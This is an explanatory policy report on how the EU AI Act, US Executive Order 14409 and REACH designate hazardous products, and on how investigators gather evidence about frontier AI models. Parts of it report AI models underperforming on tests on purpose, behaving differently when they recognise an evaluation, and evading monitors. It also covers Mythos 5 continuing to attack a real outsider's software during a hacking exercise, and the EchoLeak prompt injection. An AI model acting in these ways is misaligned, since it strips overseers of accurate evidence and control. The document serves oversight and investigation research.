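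Because of the presumption, the Commission doesn't have to prove anything about such a model. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. Suppose a company plans a training run of 10^26 operations, spread evenly over 100 days. The run will reach 10^25 operations on day 10. The company knows this when it books the chips, perhaps months before day 1, so the two weeks start then. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives the same reason for early notice, which is that training takes a lot of planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance.

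The developer can send a rebuttal with its notification. The rebuttal must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A developer might argue that it used nearly all the compute for generating video and that the model cannot write code or plan. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the category. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

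The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII: the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered end users. The annex does not weight these criteria or say how many a model must meet. This flexibility could allow the Commission to designate a model like ESM3, but it also means that a developer below the threshold cannot predict whether its model will be designated.

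The Commission may act on its own initiative or after a *qualified alert* from the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 experts who must have no conflicts of interest with AI providers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert needs a simple majority, or 31 votes if all 60 members take part. Under Article 90 (ai-act-law.eu), the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the category. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts.

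Suspicion is a low standard, but an alert imposes no duties on the developer. It allows the Commission to start asking questions but doesn't require it to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request documents from a developer. Only a third of the panel's members have to agree to that, so a minority worried about a model can seek evidence before trying to convince the rest.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months. Its reasons must be "objective, detailed and new," so a developer that wants to argue the original designation was wrong would have to go to the EU's courts instead. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again. Article 52 has no similar clause for a developer whose model entered the category through the compute presumption and who failed to rebut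 it.

Article 52 also does not require the Commission to hear a developer before designating its model. General EU law fills some of this gap. The Charter of Fundamental Rights gives anyone facing an adverse individual decision the right to be heard first, and requires EU bodies to give reasons for their decisions.

Developers of the largest models presumably notify the Commission under the compute presumption, which applies without anyone's decision. The other routes seem to be unused. As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 the Commission had not designated a model under Annex XIII and the panel had not issued an alert. Both bodies were new to the work. The Commission appointed the panel on June 1. The panel first met in person on November 23, at its second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's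 enforcement powers began on August 2, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at hacking and related work, and a threshold above which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which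 models qualify after consulting other officials.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners." The developer could also help choose these partners, which would be companies that get access before the public.

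The order was milder than some ideas officials had considered. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had floated a system like the one for approving new medicines. Earlier drafts reportedly set the access period at 90 days, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The final text says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

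The order specifies who designates a system but little else about the procedure. The only trigger it names is a request from the developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Officials will share assessments with developers "as appropriate," with no deadline. The order provides no process for appeal or reassessment, and its final section says that it creates no enforceable rights against the government. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes that developers have "limited ability to challenge" a determination. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, adds that the public cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

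There is good reason to choose the NSA, which knows more about breaking into computers than most civilian agencies and already has secure places to run such tests. But it also collects intelligence by exploiting software flaws, so a model that finds new ones could be useful to it as well as worrying. Ropes & Gray notes that foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American signals intelligence agency. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

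### What officials did about access

Officials made their first major decisions about access before the framework existed. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The whole public lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality.

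The controls came after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary, according to The Next Web (2026), a technology news site. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models. The concerns may have been sound, but a warning from one executive is a much weaker trigger than a reasoned alert approved by a majority of independent experts.

Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for about 20 partners that the government had approved. OpenAI said it had done this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news." The administration also partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed blocked, and officials had not explained why by June 29, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which draws on reporting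 by Politico.

On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The White House disputed that description, saying that week that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

On July 17 CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the government had also begun deciding which customers could use some systems. Before the change, Anthropic had decided who could use Mythos through an initiative called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar program called Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed the report and noted that the White House still called participation voluntary, though CNBC's sources disputed that.

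In early August an official told reporters that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Some details came out after representatives of more than ten companies reviewed it at the White House on August 4. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the framework covers only closed models. Advisers told the companies that the government would not, for now, test models whose weights anyone can download. The framework therefore leaves out the only kind of release that a developer cannot reverse. Officials gave the details only to companies at the meeting, and it was unclear afterward whether the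 text was final. Three officials shared the lead, and the White House had not put any one of them in charge.

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework seems to have remained secret into December.

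Six companies signed a separate, public accord with the White House in September, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On December 3 they agreed to deadlines under it, including one to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which cites Semafor. The accord is nonbinding and covers how companies check themselves, not which models the government singles out.

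### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

Adam Conner, the vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the program is voluntary "in name only." The government disclaimed any licensing power on June 2 and used export controls against Anthropic ten days later. OpenAI, having seen what happened to a competitor, then agreed to a request to limit its own launch. Conner also worries that, without public rules, an administration could show favoritism, for example by secretly giving one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other.

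Some people in the industry agree. One senior AI executive told Politico that the result was "a de facto European-style licensing regime," although the AI Act requires no license for general-purpose models. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked for a formal process. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque" and "almost vibes-based." He also said in late June that it had brought "an almost complete moratorium on new releases." That claim was too strong, or at least soon out of date, because GPT-5.6 was cleared for broad release less than two weeks later.

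The main argument for early, informal review is speed. Congress had passed no law on frontier models when Mythos appeared, and writing a federal rule with public comment often takes more than a year. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, even a month's head start lets the software's owners fix some of them before attackers can use the model. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents early access mainly as a way to strengthen cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service agrees that such a review could reveal vulnerabilities sooner. After Trump shelved a draft of the order, an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, called that draft "about as mild an intervention" as a serious government could make.

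Even Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

The argument for speed supports giving officials early access to test a model. It is a much weaker argument for letting them choose a company's customers, and it does not justify refusing to explain why Fable 5 was blocked. The word "licensing" fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Once the Commerce Department had acted, Anthropic needed the government's permission to offer its models to foreigners. OpenAI was under pressure, but no published order barred it from launching. It is hard to know whether OpenAI could have refused, because it did not try. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security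 and Emerging Technology, thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a risk to national security.

The pressure could also undermine the voluntary program. Wilson Sonsini points out that the order's disclaimer does not mention export controls, and that a covered frontier model would be "a strong candidate" for them. A developer that asks the NSA whether its model qualifies may therefore be supplying evidence for restricting it. A cautious developer might not ask, and officials would then learn about the model later than if the law simply required developers to notify them.

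### Substances of very high concern

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, lists the grounds for designating a *substance of very high concern* in Article 57. Most are specific, such as causing cancer or damaging fertility. One is open-ended and allows officials to designate other substances, such as those that disrupt hormones, case by case when there is "scientific evidence of probable serious effects" that give rise to an equivalent level of concern. The law therefore sets a standard of evidence even for dangers that its drafters did not list.

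1. A member state, or the European Chemicals Agency at the Commission's request, writes a dossier on the substance.
2. The agency announces the dossier on its website, and anyone may comment, usually for 45 days.
3. If there are comments that raise doubts about the hazard, a committee of member states considers the case. It must agree unanimously, or the decision goes to the Commission.
4. The agency adds the substance to a public *candidate list*.

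Once a substance is on the candidate list, suppliers must tell their business customers, and any consumer who asks, if a product contains more than 0.1% of it by weight. The listing does not ban the substance. After another public consultation, the Commission moves some substances to a second list, the authorization list. Each substance on that list has a *sunset date*, after which a company needs an authorization to use it. To get one, the company must show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. In early 2026 the candidate list had about 250 entries and the authorization list about 60.

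A company can challenge a listing in court. The trade association PlasticsEurope did so over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and lost. If new information shows that a substance no longer meets the criteria, the Commission must remove it from the authorization list.

| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14409 | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | Director of the NSA | Committee of member states, or the Commission if they disagree |
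| What starts it | Developer's notice, panel alert or the Commission's own initiative | Developer's request | Dossier from a member state or the chemicals agency |
| Evidence | Training compute, or the Annex XIII criteria | Result on a classified benchmark | Specific hazards, or probable serious effects of equivalent concern |
| Right of reply | Rebuttal, then the courts | None stated | Public comment, then the courts |
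| Way out | Reassessment after six months, for models designated under Annex XIII | None stated | Removal from the authorization list on new information |
| What the public sees | List of models | Nothing required | Dossier and both lists |

The most useful feature of REACH as a model for AI is that its consequences grow with the amount of procedure. Candidate listing mainly requires companies to pass on information, so a mistaken listing does limited damage. The authorization requirement comes later, after more people have had a chance to object. An AI authority could similarly require disclosure and access when it first designates a system, and restrict release only through a second decision based on stronger evidence.

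REACH is far too slow to copy directly. Musk xylene, a synthetic fragrance, went on the first candidate list in October 2008 and on the authorization list in February 2011. Its sunset date was August 2014, almost six years after the first listing. A frontier model might have several successors in that time.

Public dossiers are also easier to write about chemicals than about AI models. A laboratory can buy a sample of a fragrance and test it, and the fragrance will not change. The developer of an unreleased model may be the only one with a copy, and may retrain the model the following week. A public dossier on such a model would have to rely on evidence that the developer supplied or that officials had the power to obtain.

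### Secret and public criteria

Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmark but does not require the framework to be secret. The arguments for keeping each one secret are very different.

There are good reasons to hide the benchmark. A realistic test of hacking might include flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Even harmless test questions lose their value once developers can train a model to fail them on purpose.

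Secrecy gives less protection against gaming than it seems to, because the order lets developers ask whether a model qualifies. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100, and that a developer can submit versions of a model with any score it likes. It first submits a version that scores 50. If the answer is no, the threshold is higher, so the next version scores 75. Each answer halves the range in which the threshold could lie:

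100 ÷ 2^7 ≈ 0.8

After seven answers, the developer knows the threshold to within one point. No real developer can set a model's abilities this precisely, and the NSA could refuse to answer repeated requests. But a few answers would still allow a rough estimate, and a large company with many models could get those answers more easily than a small one.

Secret criteria also make mistakes hard to correct. If a model qualified only because testers gave it a powerful hacking tool that no customer will have, the developer could point this out only if it knew how the test worked. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated two similar models alike, so they cannot show that Conner's worry about favoritism is unfounded.

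Hiding the framework has fewer benefits. Its rules on who may ask for a review, how long officials have and who chooses the partners would hardly help a hacker. The White House has already shown the framework to large companies, which have the most to gain from gaming it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A small company preparing for a review has to guess at rules that its biggest competitors have read.

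An AI authority could publish the dangers it tests for, the deadlines, the name of the official who decides and how to appeal. It could keep the test tasks classified, much as schools publish a syllabus but keep the exam questions secret, and show a developer its own results in confidence. A judge or independent reviewer with a security clearance could see everything. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) similarly says that confidence in the benchmark will depend on balancing transparency, congressional oversight and security.

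Some officials would object to publishing the names of designated models, since a public list might tell thieves which weights to steal. But companies usually announce their models' abilities themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The objection is stronger for a model that a company uses only internally and the public doesn't know about. In that case, the authority could delay naming the model until the company had improved its security.

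Some designations will also have to be fast. If officials have good evidence that a model is about to help attackers break into hospitals, they should not have to wait 45 days for comments. They could restrict the model at once, but they would have to give the developer their reasons within days, and the restriction would lapse after a month unless they justified it to an independent reviewer. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department could still have acted against Fable 5 on June 12. It would have had to tell Anthropic why within days, and the restriction would have ended in mid-July unless a reviewer had agreed to it.

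## What an investigation is, and what evidence it needs

After an authority designates a system, it has to find out whether its concern was justified. An *investigation* is an inquiry prompted by a particular concern, in which investigators follow the evidence to establish what is true of a system or what happened. Officials can also learn about AI systems from evaluations, audits, routine supervision and incident reports, which are easier to arrange but can all leave a serious concern unresolved.

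Suppose a company tests a model called Heron on a set of hacking tasks before release. Under its safety policy, the company must add stricter safeguards if the model solves 40% of the tasks. Heron solves 22%, an outside tester gets a similar score, and the company releases it. Two months later, a customer asks Heron to look for weaknesses in the customer's own network. Heron breaks in through a flaw that is much harder to exploit than most of the test tasks were to solve, and the customer's engineers suspect that it did badly on the tests on purpose.

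They might be wrong. The testers may have given Heron too little time or poor tools. The company may have changed the model after the tests. The customer's staff may have done the hard part, or Heron may have got lucky. A testing mistake calls for better tests, and a secret change to the model might call for a penalty. If Heron did conceal an ability, officials would have reason to doubt every other test it passed.

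### Investigations and other kinds of scrutiny

| | What starts it | Who sets the scope | What the examiner looks at | What the examiner concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A planned release or a schedule | Tester and developer, in advance | The model's performance on chosen tasks | What the model can do, or tends to do, under test |
| Audit | A rule, contract or annual date | Whoever wrote the standard | Records relevant to the standard | Whether the developer met the standard |
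| Routine supervision | The company belongs to a regulated group | The supervisor | Whatever the law lets a supervisor request | Whether the company manages its risks well |
| Incident report | An event that fits a legal definition | Whoever wrote the reporting rule | What the developer knows so far | What happened, in the developer's view |
| Investigation | A particular concern | The investigators, who can widen it | Any evidence that bears on the concern | What is true or what happened, and how sure they are |

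A new evaluation of Heron would probably not show whether weak testing or deliberate failure caused its low score. If the model scored 22% again, either could still be the cause. An auditor would check whether the company ran the tests that its safety policy promised, and the company would pass because it ran them.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* describes supervision as combining powers to gather information with wide discretion for regulatory staff. It argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can work, and that frontier AI is such a case. A supervisor who visited Heron's developer every month might well hear about the customer's report. But a supervisor watches the whole company and may have little time for one model.

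There might be no incident report, because the customer had agreed to the break-in and nobody was harmed. Heron's developer could also truthfully say that it had a surprising result but no evidence of deception, so the FRONTIER Act's duty to report deception would not yet apply.

In practice these kinds of scrutiny overlap, and investigators often run evaluations of their own. A regulator may also want to investigate a suspicion before anyone gets hurt. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) places auditing before deployment and forensics after an incident, which is too narrow for that purpose. The more useful difference is that investigators can change their question. If they find that the company released a different version of Heron from the one it tested, they can stop asking whether the model was deceptive and start asking who approved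 the change.

This freedom worries developers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, usually in the company's offices. They acknowledge that such evaluators may overhear conversations, see unrelated systems or find things the company would prefer to keep quiet. A hostile official could also use a narrow suspicion as an excuse to search everything. The European Central Bank sets the scope of its bank inspections in advance, which limits this danger but would make it harder for an AI investigation to pursue an unexpected finding. An AI authority could write down its concern at the start and give a written reason each time it widened the inquiry. A court could then see where an official had overreached, though the record would not prevent it.

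### What each kind of evidence can answer

Investigators need to know exactly which model they are examining, because a company can update a model without changing its public name. They can check by comparing *hashes*, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so two copies of Heron with the same hash almost certainly have the same weights. Investigators who have the weights can also run the model under their own conditions. But the weights are billions of unlabeled numbers, and nobody can read them to learn why the model acted as it did on a particular day.

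A model with the same weights can behave very differently depending on its tools and its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer puts before each conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2025, a change to Grok's system prompt led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who examined only Grok's weights would have missed the cause. Prompts and lists of tools show what a model was told to do and what it was able to do, but not what it did.

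Logs and transcripts show what a model did. They record its inputs, its answers and each use of a tool, and often its *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. This text is very useful to investigators. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that monitors caught 80% of bad behavior on average when they could read the reasoning, and 52% when they could not.

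Transcripts can have gaps, however. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts in their inquiry at OpenAI. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced its action, and this reasoning seems to be getting less informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding of "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI also found that Astra could underperform on tests when told to, in ways that monitors built to catch this missed. So a transcript with no sign of concealment would not rule out concealment by Heron.

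Training data and reward records can show what a developer taught a model, intentionally or not. Charnock and colleagues describe an error at Anthropic that made the reward depend partly on what the model wrote in its private reasoning, in 8% of one model's reinforcement learning episodes. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. Someone who read only the finished model's transcripts could not discover the error.

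Even complete training records may not be enough to prove what caused a model's behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI had all of its own records but could only hypothesize that several changes had each looked helpful but together did harm.

Earlier test results are more useful when investigators have every attempt, not just the total score. A model that solves hard tasks and fails easy ones deserves a closer look, as does one that works out the right answer and then submits a wrong one. Results from *checkpoints*, the copies a developer saves during training, can show whether an ability suddenly vanished, but ordinary training can also damage a skill. An old test also cannot show what the model would have done with another week and better tools.

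Internal messages can establish what the company knew, when it knew it and why it went ahead. Staff can explain things that nobody wrote down. Charnock and colleagues think employees may tell an on-site evaluator about worries they have not raised with management. Staff can also point out technical weaknesses that outsiders would be unlikely to guess. For example, a METR tester working with Anthropic's internal systems found that changing a single setting could make agents' activity likely to escape monitoring. But people forget things and protect themselves, so investigators should check interviews against dated records. If Heron fooled the staff too, neither their messages nor their interviews can show that it hid an ability.

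No single item would settle Heron's case, but each explanation predicts a different pattern of evidence.

| If this is what happened | Investigators would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Heron failed on purpose | Correct working followed by wrong answers in the tests, or internal signs of deception |
| The tests were too weak | A higher score when testers allow more time or use the customer's tools |
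| The company changed the model | Different hashes, or a change log that shows later training |
| The customer's staff did the hard part | A human instruction in the logs just before the breakthrough |
| Heron got lucky | Few successes when investigators repeat the task many times |

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much of this evidence investigators can use depends on their level of access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define three levels. With *black-box* access, investigators can observe only inputs, outputs and external behavior. *Grey-box* access adds the records of a deployed system, such as logs, system prompts and tool use, but not the model's weights or training data. *White-box* access includes the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. Other writers use "grey-box" for partial access to a model's internals, so an agreement to provide grey-box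 access should list what investigators will get.

The paper describes an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorized transaction. A regulator with black-box access can show that the assistant behaves badly, but cannot tell whether the cause is the model or what the firm fed into it. The firm, with grey-box access, can rule out a suspicious document in the assistant's files as the sole cause. The model's developer traces the behavior to corrupted training examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate the regulator's conclusion as low confidence, the firm's as medium and the developer's as high.

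The party with the best evidence may also be the one at fault. A model maker that found corrupted examples in its own training data would have a strong reason to blame the financial firm instead. If the authority relies on the model maker's white-box analysis, it benefits from the company's access to the model but doesn't get an independent analysis.

Black-box access is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous if the model does it during testing. It is much less useful for explaining a failure. Ezell and colleagues tried to explain EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could work out the route of the attack from public information, but not whether Copilot had failed to recognize the instructions as malicious or had recognized them and obeyed anyway.

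The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got much further with what was effectively grey-box access. In July 2026, during one of its hacking exercises, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the transcripts and the model's full reasoning for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They noticed that Mythos 5 described its target as simulated and wanted to know whether it had simply made a mistake.

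On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers recreated the summary from just before the attack and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was real. In one set of runs, the model continued from that summary while another program simulated its tools' responses, so that the model could not harm anyone. In another set, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

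After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and off limits, but it kept attacking in every run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This is strong evidence that the attacks were not a simple mistake, because the model kept attacking in situations where, if asked, it would say that the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored finishing the task, but they call their evidence for this indirect because they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model.

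White-box access lets investigators look for signs that never appear in text. A *probe* is a small program that learns to recognize a pattern, such as deception, in the numbers a model computes as it works. *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes UK AISI's work on models that hide their abilities. In that work, probes did well at first, while a monitor that could not see inside the model did worse as the tasks got harder. The probes also got worse on larger models and harder tasks.

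With Heron's weights, investigators could also train a copy on a handful of solved hacking problems. So few examples could not teach it much that was new, which means a jump from 22% to 60% would suggest that Heron already had the ability. Heron might have hidden it, or the original testers might have failed to bring it out. Investigators would still need the transcripts of the first tests to tell which.

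### Reconstructing an event

Investigators may also lose evidence while they negotiate for access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in an AI system by how fast it disappears. The contents of the chips' memory may vanish during a single request. The full text given to the model usually disappears when the request ends, unless someone has logged it. Logs last longer if the company keeps them. Document stores and agents' saved memories survive but keep changing. Weights and training data last longest.

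The model's developer usually holds the evidence that lasts longest, and the most short-lived evidence exists only if someone set up recording beforehand. Investigators therefore depend on decisions the developer made before anyone was suspicious. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. If Heron's developer followed the same 30-day rule, the customer's report would arrive after the developer had deleted the logs from Heron's first month. Those logs might have shown other customers getting similar results.

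Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest a workflow, which investigators could apply to Heron as follows.

1. Establish what they can reach, and ask the company for the rest at once.
2. Copy the evidence that will disappear soonest, starting with any live records and the logs nearest their deletion date.
3. Calculate a hash of each file, note the time, and record everyone who handles it, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
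4. Take dated copies of anything that changes, such as document stores and settings.
5. Analyze the evidence, and state separately how confident they are in each finding.

The paper calls this a first scaffold that nobody has yet tested on a large set of real cases. It also names a missing tool, *model version attestation*, which would be a verifiable, timestamped record tying a behavior to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. A hash of Heron's weights identifies a file, but it does not prove that the company's servers were running that file when the customer used the model. Without such a record, a regulator who tests Heron in May might be testing a different system from the one that broke into the network in March.

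Even the right version may behave differently the second time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the websites and tools they use also change. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of UK AISI's 43 runs, or about 21%. If each run is independent and has the same chance *p* of showing the behavior, then the chance of missing it in *n* runs is:

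(1 − p)^n

If a behavior appears in 21% of runs, investigators who repeated the task five times would have a 31% chance of never seeing it. They would need 13 runs to reduce that chance below 5%. For a behavior that appears in 1% of runs, they would need 299. A company that says it tried and failed to reproduce a problem should therefore say how many times it tried.

A replay also has to look real to the model. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction because it too often recognized the setting as simulated. In 89% of runs in their other simulated exercises, Astra stated in its reasoning that its tools' results were fabricated.

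### When a model suspects a test

Some models can recognize an evaluation and behave differently because of it, which makes a clean result weaker evidence. Suppose officials think that there is a 10% chance that Heron has a dangerous skill. Their test detects the skill in 90% of models that have it, and it never raises a false alarm. If Heron passes, the chance that it has the skill falls to:

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

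Now suppose that a model with the skill recognizes the test 80% of the time and always fails on purpose when it does. The test now detects the skill in only 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of such models, and misses it in 82%. After a clean result, the chance is:

(0.1 × 0.82) ÷ (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9) ≈ 8.4%

The officials have learned almost nothing. Running the test again may not help, because a model that recognized it once will probably recognize it again.

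In UK AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, in only 2% of runs. Three later Anthropic models attempted such attacks in at most 1% of runs, but their reasoning was much more likely to raise the possibility of an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to training.

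A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. It may attack targets it thinks are simulated because it expects no one to get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such attacks seriously, partly because Mythos 5 called a real person simulated and attacked them. A bad test result is therefore still a good reason to investigate, and an investigation may need to continue even after a clean result.

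The problem seems to be growing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a study from May, had already noted that frontier models increasingly recognize tests and adjust their behavior. The 25 experts interviewed for that study disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence.

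Developers measure how often their models suspect they are being tested, but it is harder to measure how much that suspicion changes the models' behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the company's report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had examined the model's internals during behavioral audits and found that test awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of whether test awareness made the model behave better or worse. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its assessment the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

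Investigators can compare runs in which a model suspects it is being tested with runs in which it does not. With white-box access, they can also try to suppress the internal signal of that suspicion and see what changes. The most convincing evidence usually comes from real work. In Heron's case, the customer's logs are stronger evidence than another clean test because the model was doing a real job that nobody had designed to examine it. Even this evidence is imperfect, since some models write that they are in a simulation when they are working for real users.

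### Skill, time and computing power

Heron's investigators would need someone who can judge a difficult hack, someone who can analyze a model's internals, and someone who knows how to preserve evidence and question witnesses. Few organizations have all three. Charnock and colleagues expect that the few qualified evaluators would have to take staff off other work, such as testing models before release.

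Outside testers are already short of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers had only days to study a new model, down from weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with capped usage, so they cannot run large tests. If Heron's investigators needed 299 runs of a four-hour task, and the company let them run two at a time, the testing would take almost 25 days of continuous running.

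Good tests are also expensive to build. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished flaws. He would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it.

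Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says many of these difficulties arise because access is voluntary. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. If a company can shut investigators out, they have a reason to avoid awkward questions, and this is the main argument for legal powers to demand evidence.

Hiring more staff would not solve the problem of reading the logs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's 2026 search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic first had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering material to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs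 of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person who spent five minutes on each of those 9.2 million and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 383 years to read them all.

Investigators therefore have to use AI to read logs, and they need to know how much it misses. The better way to measure this is to hide transcripts of known incidents among the others and count how many the AI finds. Anthropic's wider search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four incidents make a very small test. UK AISI used hand-picked examples to check an AI monitor that looked for cheating by models, and still treated the monitor's count as a minimum. Checking a random sample of the discarded transcripts would not tell investigators enough. If they read 299 and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% contained an incident,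 but 1% of the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan set aside is 4.7 million.

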